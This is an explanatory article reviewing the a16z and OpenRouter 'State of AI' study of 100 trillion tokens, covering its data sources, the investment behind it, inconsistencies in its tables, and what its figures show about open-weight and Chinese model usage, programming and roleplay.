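# The a16z and OpenRouter "State of AI" study of 100 trillion tokens (2025)

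## How the study was made and whose traffic it counts

*State of AI*, by Malika Aubakirova, Alex Atallah and colleagues, is a study of how people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published it in December 2025 with OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of AI models. The study uses records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published large studies of their own customers. OpenRouter's records are unusual because they cover rival companies' models, though only for customers who choose to use them through OpenRouter.

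### What OpenRouter does

A company that wants to build a language model into its product can sign up with a provider, either the model's maker or another firm that runs the model on its own computers, and write code for that provider's API (the interface through which programs send it requests). Each additional provider means another account, another price list and more code. OpenRouter removes most of this work. A developer buys credits, writes code for one API and names a model in each request. OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider that runs the model, returns the answer and deducts the cost. If several providers run the same model, OpenRouter can choose among them by price or speed and switch to another when one fails. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 providers on the platform for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone may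 host, and two for OpenAI's GPT-5 (OpenAI and its partner Microsoft).

OpenRouter earns its income from a fee on spending. It adds 5.5% to each purchase of credits, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Customers who already have an account with a provider such as OpenAI can connect it and pay 5% of what the request would have cost on OpenRouter.

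In *State of AI*, the post that announced the study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put OpenRouter's user base at more than 5 million developers. A "user" may be a hobbyist, a company, or an application that serves thousands of its own customers through a single account.

### The authors and a16z's stake

Five people are credited as authors: Malika Aubakirova and Anjney Midha of a16z, and Alex Atallah, Chris Clark and Justin Summerville of OpenRouter, where Atallah was co-founder and chief executive. Aubakirova designed the analysis, carried it out and wrote the paper. OpenRouter's staff supplied the platform and the data, and Midha shaped the framing.

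a16z was also an investor in OpenRouter. Midha (2025), in *Investing in OpenRouter*, announced on 26 June 2025 that the firm had led OpenRouter's round, and added that Midha and Atallah had been friends since their undergraduate days. There were in fact two rounds, according to Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload*: a $12.5 million seed round in February 2025, which a16z led, and a $28 million Series A in April, which Menlo Ventures led. Casado (2026), in *OpenRouter & Stripe*, writing for a16z, confirms that the firm made the seed deal and invested again in the Series A. So the money went in months before the study came out. The valuation in mid-2025 was around $500 million. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for an undisclosed price, which Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*,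 gave as $7.5 billion or more on the strength of press reports.

The study names both employers under its title. Neither its section on limitations nor its section on contributions mentions the investment.

OpenRouter's commercial interest matters more for some findings than for others. The counts of tokens by model would be hard to distort, since OpenRouter publishes such counts on its website and outside economists, including Demirer and colleagues, have collected and analysed them. The interest could more easily affect how the counts are interpreted. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the mixture of many models is "a fundamental property of the market" and that developers increasingly favour using several together, which is the service OpenRouter sells. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month more than half of firms rely on a single model, and most of the others still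 send over 90% of their usage to one. That finding is less convenient for OpenRouter's business, but it is compatible with a market of many models, since different firms can rely on different ones.

### Tokens and other terms

A token is roughly four characters of English. *Prompt tokens* are the text sent to a model, and *completion tokens* are the text it generates, including any reasoning hidden from the user. The study adds the two together. Most of its results are *token shares*, meaning the percentage of all tokens in a period that went to a given model, group of models or use.

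A token share measures the proportion of tokens, not of requests, users or money. If a programmer's tool sends a model several files of code and gets back a correction, using 20,000 tokens in all, that one request counts as much as forty chat requests of 500 tokens each. Even if the forty came from forty different people, the programmer would account for half of the total. The effect grows in long sessions because an application generally has to resend the earlier conversation with each new turn, and those tokens count every time.

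An *open-weight* model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. The study calls these models "open source" or OSS. A *proprietary* model is available only through its maker's service or a licensed host. *Reasoning models* are trained to work through steps before they answer. A *tool call* is a model's request to run an outside function, such as a search or a program, and *agentic inference* is the study's name for multi-step work with tools. A *cohort* is the group of users who first used a given model in the same month.

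### The records and the two versions

For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the provider, the token counts, the speed, and details such as whether the user cancelled or the model called a tool. The authors had billions of these records, without names or any of the text. The records go back about two years, but most of the analysis by model and by price covers 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with tokens summed by week. Data on subject matter starts only in May 2025 and comes from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts.

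The study has two versions. The first appeared on OpenRouter's website in December 2025, and the second appeared on 15 January 2026 on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers. Both give the same totals for each maker of open-weight models. In the arXiv version, Aubakirova and colleagues dropped the tables of usage by continent and by country, changed the number of providers from 70 to 60, and moved adult content from its own category into roleplay. They also added a passage on consent.

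When the study came out, several readers on a programmers' forum were disturbed that OpenRouter classified its customers' prompts at all. One objected that the paper stresses at length that its authors never saw any text, then spends many pages on what the text was about. Another had expected a paid service to pass prompts along without inspecting them. A third thought no bank or hospital would send data through an intermediary that runs even a small sample of prompts through a Google classifier. Other readers defended the authors, who received only the labels. A reply signed "Alex" from OpenRouter, presumably Atallah, explained that the company keeps no prompts or completions unless customers opt in, which earns them a 1% discount, and that the classifying service neither stores the text nor trains on it. The arXiv version states more formally that OpenRouter samples nobody without consent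 and that customers who prefer privacy can keep their data out of the analysis entirely.

This settles part of the complaint but raises a question about the data. Both versions describe the classified prompts as a random sample of *all* prompts. If only customers who took the discount were eligible, the sample is random only among those customers, and nobody outside OpenRouter knows how they differ from the rest. The table of languages is even harder to reconcile with the opt-in. According to its caption, it uses the detected language of prompts "across all OpenRouter traffic", but software has to read a prompt to detect its language, and the methods section describes no such step.

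### Where the traffic comes from

For the location figures, Aubakirova and colleagues used the country attached to each account's payment method or registration because they judged internet addresses too imprecise. They acknowledge that people may use a shared account from a different country, and that a large company may bill all its regions through one office. The same must be true of applications, so traffic from a roleplay app with a Californian bank account counts as American wherever its players live.

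On that basis, the website version gives the United States 47.17% of tokens, Singapore 9.21%, Germany 7.51% and China 6.01%. South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and India each have between 1.6% and 2.9%. By continent, North America has 47.22%, Asia 28.61% and Europe 21.32%. South America, Oceania and Africa together have under 3%.

The country and continent tables are inconsistent. Canada's share is 1.90%, which brings the United States and Canada to 49.07%, more than the figure for all of North America. The North American total appears to leave out Canada, in which case another continent's share is too high. The error is under two percentage points and changes no conclusion, but it suggests that nobody checked one table against the other. The arXiv version does not include either table.

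"State of AI" emphasises Asia's rise from about 13% to about 31% over the period. These figures are shares of spending in the geography chapter but shares of "total token demand" in the discussion. The two measures can differ widely because the platform's models range in price from a few cents to about $35 per million tokens, so a region that buys cheap models can have a large share of tokens and a small share of spending. The chart's title refers to spending, so that is probably the right reading.

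Singapore, a country of about six million people, accounts for nearly a third of Asia's tokens. Readers on the forum suspected that much of this was Chinese usage. Several American AI companies do not serve customers in China, and Singapore is a natural place to get around that. The study located users by billing, so a Singaporean subsidiary or bank card, which one participant suggested, would place a user there. A VPN, the first suggestion, makes a connection appear to come from another country, but would probably not be enough on its own. If all of Singapore's traffic were really Chinese, China's share would be about 15%, second only to that of the United States. No published figure shows whether the suspicion is right. Simplified Chinese makes up 4.95% of tokens, which gives it no obvious support but is weak evidence either way. English makes up 82.87%, far more than the English-speaking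 countries' share of billing, so many customers elsewhere must be sending English prompts.

### How representative the traffic is

Aubakirova and colleagues call their data "a representative cross-section" of how developers and end users work with language models, citing OpenRouter's scale and diversity. They are more modest in their limitations section, where they write that the platform offers "only a partial view" that excludes enterprise usage, locally hosted models and closed internal systems, and that readers should treat the results as indicative patterns, not definitive measurements. The second description is the right one, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for customers who never appear in the data.

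Many customers are missing from the study because their traffic doesn't pass through OpenRouter. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to leading models through their cloud platforms, and Nagle and Yue point out that organisations with security concerns tend to sign contracts directly with the makers of proprietary models. One forum participant who works in legal technology reported that law firms mostly use models inside Microsoft's cloud or on their own machines, and had heard much the same from friends in health care. Programmers who use AI heavily often pay a flat monthly fee for Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which costs them less than paying per request, and that traffic goes straight to the maker. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT are missing too. The study also loses track of people who try several models on OpenRouter, settle on one, and then open an account with its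 maker to save the 5.5% fee. This affects any claim about loyalty to models, since some of the most settled users will look like users who left.

Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at "just under 1%" of the market for language-model inference, meaning running trained models for customers. Its share of spending may be smaller. Their estimates imply that customers spent about $180 million through the platform in 2025, roughly 0.5% of the $35.1 billion they take as their main figure for the whole market. The launch post compares OpenRouter, more flatteringly, with OpenAI's API alone. OpenRouter handled over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November, about an eighth of the API's October average of 8.6 trillion a day.

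The sample is small, and it is hard to tell which way it is biased. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's users are probably more inclined to use open-weight models than other customers are, because they sought out a service built for switching between models. But the data leaves out people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, which biases it in the opposite direction. A few very large customers may also distort the totals. "State of AI" traces one jump in tool use across the whole platform to a single account.

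Some evidence supports the study. Demirer and colleagues checked many of the patterns they found on OpenRouter against usage by companies on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and confirmed them. On both, for instance, most demand goes to models well below the most capable ones available. Because Azure's customers include the sort of firm that tends to be missing from OpenRouter's data, this agreement supports using OpenRouter to learn how customers choose among models. It is much weaker support for treating a particular percentage as a worldwide figure.

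OpenRouter has grown sharply since the study. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* gives 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November 2026, against 7.18 trillion a year earlier. The later figure is 29 times the earlier one and about twice the study's headline total. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) counted over 10 million developers and companies and more than 10 trillion tokens a day. Users had roughly doubled since the study's launch while tokens had risen about tenfold, so the average customer was sending around five times as much. Yicai Global cautions against reading the platform's figures as global market share, because they leave out model makers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps.

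## Token counts by model: the share of open-weight and Chinese models

Every request to OpenRouter specifies a model, so tokens can be counted by model without sampling requests or guessing their subject matter. This makes the counts the most reliable data in the study. Aubakirova and colleagues found that proprietary models handled most tokens throughout the period, while the share handled by open-weight models grew to about a third by late 2025.

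Much of the growth in open-weight models' share came from China, in which the study includes Taiwan and Hong Kong. Chinese open-weight models' weekly share of tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. It averaged 13.0%, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere and about 70% for proprietary models from outside China. Proprietary Chinese models presumably make up most of the remaining 3% or so.

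The share of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong new ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and it stayed up after the first weeks. From this, Aubakirova and colleagues infer "genuine production use rather than short-term experimentation". That is plausible, but weekly totals could also stay high if new experimenters kept replacing the old ones.

### Tokens by developer

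The study ranks the ten largest developers of open-weight models by the number of tokens those models processed from November 2024 to November 2025. OpenAI and Google rank low because the list leaves out their proprietary models.

| Developer | Country | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 14.37 | 42.5% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5.59 | 16.5% |
| Meta | United States | 3.96 | 11.7% |
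| Mistral AI | France | 2.92 | 8.6% |
| OpenAI | United States | 1.65 | 4.9% |
| MiniMax | China | 1.26 | 3.7% |
| Z.ai | China | 1.18 | 3.5% |
| TNGTech | Germany | 1.13 | 3.3% |
| Moonshot AI | China | 0.92 | 2.7% |
| Google | United States | 0.82 | 2.4% |

DeepSeek's lead was larger at the start, when two of its models, V3 and R1, together accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues date this to late 2024, which can't be right, because DeepSeek released V3 only at the end of December and R1 in January 2025. By late 2025 no single model accounted for more than 25% of open-weight tokens, and five to seven models shared most of the usage. "State of AI" describes this change as the end of a near-monopoly.

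Open-weight usage was more concentrated by company than by model. Tunguz (2025), in *The Bifurcation in the AI Market*, used the study's data to show that DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens, counting all its models, fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40%.

### A discrepancy in the Chinese share

Chinese models have a larger share in the table than in the weekly averages. The five Chinese developers account for 23.32 trillion of the 33.80 trillion tokens in the table, or 69%. Including TNGTech, which builds its models from DeepSeek's, would raise this to 72%. The weekly averages, 13.0% for Chinese open-weight models and 13.7% for others, imply that Chinese models had about 49% of open-weight use. Aubakirova and colleagues don't mention the difference.

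The averaging method probably explains much of the difference. A plain average of weekly shares weights every week equally, whereas the table adds up tokens, so busy weeks count for more. A growth rate in Gülen (2026), *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, implies that OpenRouter handled just under 1 trillion tokens a week in February 2025. By late November it was handling more than 7 trillion. Chinese models made most of their gains in the second half of the year, so the token totals give those gains more weight.

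As a made-up example, suppose Chinese models account for 5% of tokens and other open-weight models for 15% in a week of 1 trillion tokens, and then for 21% and 12% in a week of 7 trillion. Their average weekly shares are almost equal, at 13% and 13.5%. But Chinese models process 1.52 trillion tokens in total and the others 0.99 trillion, so Chinese models account for 61% of open-weight use.

Developers outside the top ten may account for some of the remaining gap, if most of them are not Chinese, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it. To bring the Chinese share down from 69% to 49%, they would together need about 14 trillion tokens. None of them can have more than Google's 0.82 trillion, so there would have to be at least 18 of them, nearly all with about as many tokens as Google.

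### Model size

Aubakirova and colleagues also sorted open-weight models by their number of parameters. Small models have fewer than 15 billion, medium models have 15 to 70 billion, and large models have 70 billion or more. The medium and large groups overlap at exactly 70 billion, the size of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one of the major releases marked on the study's charts.

Small models lost share over the year, although developers kept releasing new ones. Medium models had negligible use until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Mistral Small 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B then competed with it. Large models gained share too, and customers split their usage among several, including Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

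*State of AI* calls the move to large models a "flight to quality", but a model's total size is a poor guide to what it costs to run. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter model uses only 22 billion parameters per token, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A customer who moved to it from a medium model may not be using more parameters per token than before.

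Small models' share of use on OpenRouter has fallen, but their total use could still have risen, because they are the easiest models to run on one's own hardware and OpenRouter has no record of anyone who does so. The website version of the study doesn't mention this. In the arXiv version, Aubakirova and colleagues added a paragraph acknowledging it and limiting the finding to OpenRouter. They kept their earlier suggestion that the era of small models dominating the open-source ecosystem "might be behind", which data from one platform cannot support.

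Download counts give a different impression from token counts. In Luong's figures for November and December 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, was a 7-billion-parameter model that writes captions for videos. A download is only weak evidence of use, but OpenRouter's data would miss this kind of small, specialised model.

### How readers took the 30%

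Several news reports presented the peak Chinese share on OpenRouter as a share of worldwide use. In *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, Shah (2025) wrote for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News that Chinese models accounted for nearly 30% of "total global use of the technology". Gizmochina and TechStory made much the same claim. The Chinese share came close to 30% only in the best weeks and averaged 13%. Both figures are shares of tokens on OpenRouter, which has under 1% of the market. Shah gives the 13% average further down, but also presents it as a worldwide figure.

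Tunguz, a venture capitalist, saw hardly any growth in the open-weight share in the same data. In his account, it was stable at 22 to 25% of tokens, rose briefly to 35% when use of Chinese models grew quickly in mid-2025, and then fell back. "State of AI" describes steady growth to about a third, which is hard to reconcile with his account. If the open-weight total hardly changed while the Chinese part of it grew from almost nothing, Chinese models must have taken most of their share from other open-weight models, such as Meta's, and not from OpenAI or Anthropic.

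Policy analysts used the study less than reporters did. Luong's paper does not cite it, and its only reference to OpenRouter is an endnote citing the rankings page, attached to a remark that Chinese government figures on tokens are not comparable with American data. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) list OpenRouter's statistics as one of several indicators of adoption and warn that no central source has the full picture. They take their own adoption figures from Hugging Face, where Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8%.

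Luong repeats another figure from a16z, a partner's "rough estimate" that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models. In Gülen's much narrower version, Martin Casado of a16z estimated that about 80% of startups *that use open-source models* run Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) also limits the figure to users of open-source tools, but describes what appears to be the same estimate as "research" about developers worldwide.

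### Price and spending in 2025

Nagle and Yue, who also worked with OpenRouter data, put the open-weight share lower than either Tunguz or "State of AI" did. In their figures, proprietary models had 80% of tokens in an average month and more than 95% of revenue. These shares are consistent because proprietary models cost about six times as much per token, and at that ratio 80% of the tokens would bring in 96% of the revenue.

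Nagle and Yue were puzzled that customers paid so much for proprietary models with so little visible advantage. These models scored only about 10% better on benchmarks, and open-weight models typically caught up within three to six months. Customers still used proprietary models even when an open-weight alternative was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue calculate that switching would have saved OpenRouter's customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what they spent. When they scale this up to the whole market, their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion.

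The larger figure assumes that other companies choose models much as OpenRouter's customers do. Both figures are also based only on price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue accept that customers may have good reasons to keep their current models, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models. Customers would therefore have had to give up something they valued to get some of the "savings".

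### The equilibrium in 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that open-weight and proprietary models had reached an "equilibrium", with open-weight models at roughly 30% of tokens. They gave no reason to think the share would return to that level if it changed, and by their own account it had been rising all year. Their claim was out of date within three months.

In February 2026 Gülen reported that Chinese models had 61% of OpenRouter's total tokens, but that was their share of the tokens that went to the ten most used models (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion). The whole platform handled about 12.1 trillion, so Chinese models had at least 44% of the total, not counting those outside the top ten.

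The week was also unusual because two coding tools, Kilo Code and Cline, had been giving away access to MiniMax M2.5. That model came first with 2.45 trillion tokens, nearly three times its total for the week before. Without M2.5, Chinese models had 46% of the other nine models' tokens. Even with these corrections, the Chinese share was far above its best weeks of 2025.

The Chinese share remained high after the promotions. In mid-March, the five Chinese models in the top nine processed 7.36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.54 trillion for the four American ones, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which covers the nine largest developers each week, puts the share of Chinese laboratories at 52% in April, up from 15% a year earlier. By June, open-weight models from all countries had 69% of the tokens that analysts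 could classify as open or proprietary. In July, the top five models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Chinese models were still ahead in the week to 22 November, their thirtieth week in a row by Yicai Global's count.

American companies account for much of this. eWeek, citing Bloomberg, reported in July that about 60% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter went through Chinese models. The same article included a separate estimate of under 10% for a year earlier. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer and one of the study's authors, described Chinese open-weight models as "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms."

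### Tokens and money since the study

Measuring models by their share of tokens favors cheap ones. By Gülen's figures, M2.5 cost $0.30 per million prompt tokens in February, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5. If all 2.45 trillion of M2.5's tokens in its winning week had been prompt tokens, they would have cost $735,000. The same money would have bought 147 billion prompt tokens on Opus.

Across the whole platform, if proprietary models still cost six times as much per token as open-weight ones, an open-weight share of 69% of tokens would amount to about 27% of spending. The price ratio has probably changed since 2025, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how proprietary models could process a minority of tokens and still receive most of the spending. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% after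 March 2026 as customers moved to Chinese models. Asplund says those models started from "a small fraction" of usage in March, but the rankings for February and March contradict this. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* page now uses tokens for its main list and share of spending for the leading models in each task.

Open-weight models have a smaller share of usage among large companies in 2026 than they had on OpenRouter in 2025. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on AI in enterprises, puts open-source models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and at 4% of spending. Menlo has a financial interest in the subject, since it is an investor in Anthropic, which it credits with 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, and it led OpenRouter's Series A. Still, if Menlo measures usage in tokens, its percentages imply that proprietary models cost between five and six times as much per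 token as open-source ones, which is close to Nagle and Yue's ratio.

*How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Besides OpenRouter's shares, Lambert follows the volumes disclosed by Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, which run open-weight models for paying customers and whose announcements are partly marketing. In early November 2026, Fireworks said it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. OpenRouter's total traffic that month, including proprietary models, was about 30 trillion tokens a day.

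## What people used the models for: programming and roleplay

To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter took a small sample of prompts and used software to estimate each one's subject from part of its text. From the results, Aubakirova and colleagues reported that programming grew to more than half of all tokens in 2025. They also found that roleplay, interactive fiction in which the model usually plays a character, made up more than half of the tokens that open-weight models processed.

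### How OpenRouter classified prompts

OpenRouter sampled about 0.25% of prompts and sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each to Google's cloud text classifier. The classifier returns one or more labels from a fixed list of topics, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Aubakirova and colleagues ignored labels that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest into categories they defined. Programming, for instance, combines Google's programming label with everything under computer science. Roleplay combines role-playing games with some of the labels under arts and entertainment.

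A thousand characters is about 250 tokens. Coding requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, so the classifier processes only about 1% of the text, but its label determines the category for all 20,000 tokens. The opening may not be the user's own words, because applications usually start a prompt with their own instructions to the model. If OpenRouter included these instructions in the sample, a request to draft an email in a coding tool may be counted as programming.

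The classifier may have mislabeled prompts in some of the smaller categories. "Machine Learning & AI" accounts for 80.4% of science tokens, and "Intelligent Assistants" and "Productivity Software" together account for about 65% of technology tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that most scientific queries are questions about AI. But the classifier may have based its labels on instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, in which case few of the queries labeled as science are about science.

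"State of AI" reports no check of its category labels against human judgment, so their error rate is unknown. It says that some prompts received several labels but doesn't explain how it divided those prompts' tokens among categories. Most of its charts also leave out "Others", the prompts that fit no category. If "Others" made up 20% of tokens, a category with 50% of a chart would have 40% of the total.

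The arXiv version moves adult content into roleplay, which should have raised roleplay's share of open-weight tokens, but both versions give 52%. Both also put adult content at 15.4% of roleplay, so the original charts probably already included it and the arXiv version only corrected the description. Without adult content, roleplay would fall to about 44% of open-weight tokens, assuming adult content is as common in open-weight roleplay as in roleplay generally.

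### Programming

Programming rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to over 50% in the last weeks of the data. The starting figure is doubtful because consistent labelling began only in May. Either "early 2025" means May or the 11% comes from older labels, in which case some of the rise may reflect better labelling.

Free access probably helped too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a model free for part of the period, and programming often made up more than 80% of its tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming by provider for this reason. They don't mention leaving it out of the chart of programming's overall share.

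Among the remaining providers, Anthropic had more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period and first fell below that level in the week of 17 November. Google held steady at about 15%, while OpenAI rose from roughly 2% in July to about 8%. The text gives these figures as shares of spending, but the chart's caption refers to shares of requests, which could be very different because Anthropic's models are expensive. In the study, programming tokens cost around $0.73 per million on average, compared with $1.94 for Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic's coding customers paid about the Sonnet price, 60% of the spending would have bought only about 23% of the programming tokens.

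Open-weight models processed a small share of programming tokens. According to the arXiv version, they had about a third of all tokens, and programming made up 15 to 20% of theirs. Given programming's share of all tokens, this implies that they processed roughly a tenth to an eighth of programming tokens. Chinese models accounted for most of that open-weight programming in mid-2025, helped by Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder. Open-weight models from elsewhere then overtook them, but lost some share in the final weeks. The authors credit the shift away from Chinese models to OpenAI's GPT-OSS and "LLaMA-2 Code". The second is an odd explanation because Meta released its Llama 2 coding models in 2023.

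### Roleplay

Within roleplay, nearly 60% of tokens fell under Google's label for role-playing games. Another 15.6% fell under "Writers Resources", about the same as adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that people use models less as casual chatbots than as "structured roleplaying or character engines". The labels are weak evidence for this, because they were based on the first 1,000 characters, which may include a description of a character and none of the conversation that follows.

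Chinese open-weight models had a more even mix of uses than open-weight models as a whole. Roleplay made up about 33% of their tokens, and programming and technology together made up 39%. The authors call the 39% a "combined majority", although it is less than half.

The study is inconsistent about which models handle roleplay. According to the caption of the relevant chart, the traffic is split about evenly between Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models. According to the text, it is split about evenly between non-Chinese open-weight models (43%) and proprietary models (42%), which leaves 15% for Chinese open-weight models. The text is more likely to be right, because it also gives a full set of figures for May: 70% proprietary, 22% non-Chinese open-weight and 8% Chinese. On those figures, the open-weight share of roleplay rose from 30% to 58% in about six months.

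### What each developer's models did

The averages conceal large differences between developers. The percentages below are shares of each developer's own tokens.

| Developer | Programming | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80%, including technology | Very little roleplay or general Q&A |
| OpenAI | 29% in late 2025 | Technology 29%; science fell from over half to under 15% |
| Google | About 18% in late 2025, and falling | Science about 10%, law and policy about 5%, also translation |
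| xAI | Often over 80% | Broader from late November, when consumer apps offered its model free |
| DeepSeek | Small, with a slight rise in late summer | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 40 to 60% | Roleplay rose in September and October, then fell |

DeepSeek and Qwen are both Chinese open-weight models, but their customers use them for nearly opposite purposes. Any claim about what people use "Chinese models" for therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek's share of the traffic in the period it covers.

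Some of these figures are uncertain. Tunguz, using OpenRouter's data for November, puts programming at only 27% of Qwen's tokens, well below the range that Aubakirova and colleagues say held throughout. OpenAI's fall in science is also doubtful if the science label partly picks up instructions about AI. A few large applications could then have caused the fall by changing their instructions or moving to another provider, even if people were doing as much science as before.

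### Roleplay's share of all tokens

Programming was the largest use of the models overall and roleplay the second largest, though roleplay ranked first among open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues blur this distinction in a16z's own summary when they ask why roleplay is "so dominant across models", although it made up only a very small share of Anthropic's traffic.

The study gives no figure for roleplay's share of all tokens, but its other figures allow an estimate. If open-weight models had 30 to 33% of tokens in late 2025 and 52% of those tokens were roleplay, open-weight roleplay alone would be 16 to 17% of all tokens. If open-weight models also handled 58% of roleplay, as the text implies, total roleplay would be 27 to 30% of all tokens. The estimate assumes that all the figures apply to the same weeks and that prompts without a usable label resemble the rest.

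The upper range is probably too high. It would mean that about one in six proprietary tokens was roleplay, which is hard to reconcile with the profiles of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It would also leave only about a fifth of all tokens for everything other than programming and roleplay, when technology alone was 29% of OpenAI's tokens. A roleplay share of about 20 to 25% of all tokens seems more plausible, and 16% is close to a minimum unless the 52% figure is wrong.

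Aubakirova and colleagues make roleplay sound bigger than this when they describe its volume as "nearly rivaling programming". They base that description on a chart of cost against usage with logarithmic axes, where a category with half as many tokens as another can appear close to it. The chart also appears to show totals for a longer period, and programming's lead was smaller before the autumn.

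### Why roleplay was so large

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the popularity of open-weight models for roleplay mainly to weaker content filters. These models also cost less, and developers can adapt them to particular characters. Cost matters because roleplay sessions can last for thousands of messages, and the application has to keep resending the character descriptions and earlier dialogue. A small number of devoted users can therefore generate many tokens. Some are willing to pay more, and one participant in the forum discussion of the study knew people who spent $1,000 a month on roleplay because they wanted the best models.

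Several commentators thought OpenRouter's own features attracted roleplay traffic. Two popular roleplay applications, SillyTavern and Janitor AI, can run on it. Customers can try many models through one account, sometimes for free, and OpenRouter has no rule of its own against adult content, according to one commentator. Another thought roleplayers liked having an intermediary between their account details and the model's maker. In support of the commentators' view, one edition of OpenRouter's rankings page listed Janitor AI first among public apps that allow tracking, with 50.2 billion tokens, ahead of the coding tool Kilo Code with 46.2 billion.

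Some of the requests labelled as roleplay are surely ordinary work, as other readers suspected, because people often begin a work request with a phrase such as "act as a senior tax expert" in the hope of a better answer. But such errors are unlikely to explain most of the category. Google's label is for role-playing *games*, and a prompt about tax would more naturally be labelled finance. The popularity of Janitor AI is also independent evidence of demand for roleplay, since it doesn't depend on the classifier.

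### Comparison with ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of their own customers found very different patterns of use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from consumer accounts and found that 4.2% concerned programming, 0.4% games and role play, and 1.4% writing fiction. Roleplay would make up less than 10% of messages even if it included all fiction writing, all "creative ideation" (3.9%) and all "self-expression" (4.3%, which includes role play).

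In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* that "State of AI" cites, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with Claude to a list of occupational tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of the records from Anthropic's API. The report has no comparable figure for roleplay because a list of occupational tasks is poorly suited to measuring recreation.

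Some of the gap comes from the different units the studies used. OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations or API records, while OpenRouter counted tokens, and programming prompts on OpenRouter averaged three to four times the length of general ones. If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's API, its 44% of records would be 70 to 76% of tokens. Programming and technology made up a similar share of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter, at 80% or more, so the two studies of Claude may agree quite well.

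The same adjustment raises ChatGPT's 4.2% to only about 12 to 15%, far below OpenRouter's 50%. Most of the remaining difference must come from who the customers are. ChatGPT's consumer accounts belong largely to people asking for advice, information or help with writing, while OpenRouter's customers are developers and the users of their applications. The difference in roleplay probably also comes from who uses each service, because people who want fiction that a mainstream chatbot would refuse to write have a reason to go elsewhere. Neither roleplay's 52% share of open-weight tokens nor its 0.4% share of ChatGPT messages is a good estimate of how much people use AI for roleplay in general.

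### Changes in 2026

OpenRouter now sorts requests differently, using four broad groups listed in its technical documentation page *Task classification market share*: code, data, agent and general. It publishes each task's share of sampled requests as well as its share of tokens, so readers can see how much long prompts inflate the figures for coding. The shares still exclude prompts that fit no category. Roleplay isn't one of the broad groups, so the shares don't continue the 2025 series for it.

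The ranking of apps has changed a lot. In mid-September 2026, none of the ten largest apps on OpenRouter's list had a description that mentioned roleplay. At least six were coding agents, including Claude Code, Kilo Code and Cline, and the largest, Hermes Agent, was a general-purpose agent with 1.61 trillion tokens. Roleplay use may not have shrunk, though. The tenth app had 90.5 billion tokens, so if the two rankings cover equal periods, Janitor AI could have grown by three-quarters since it ranked first and still have missed the top ten.

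## Indirect measures: agents, user retention and price

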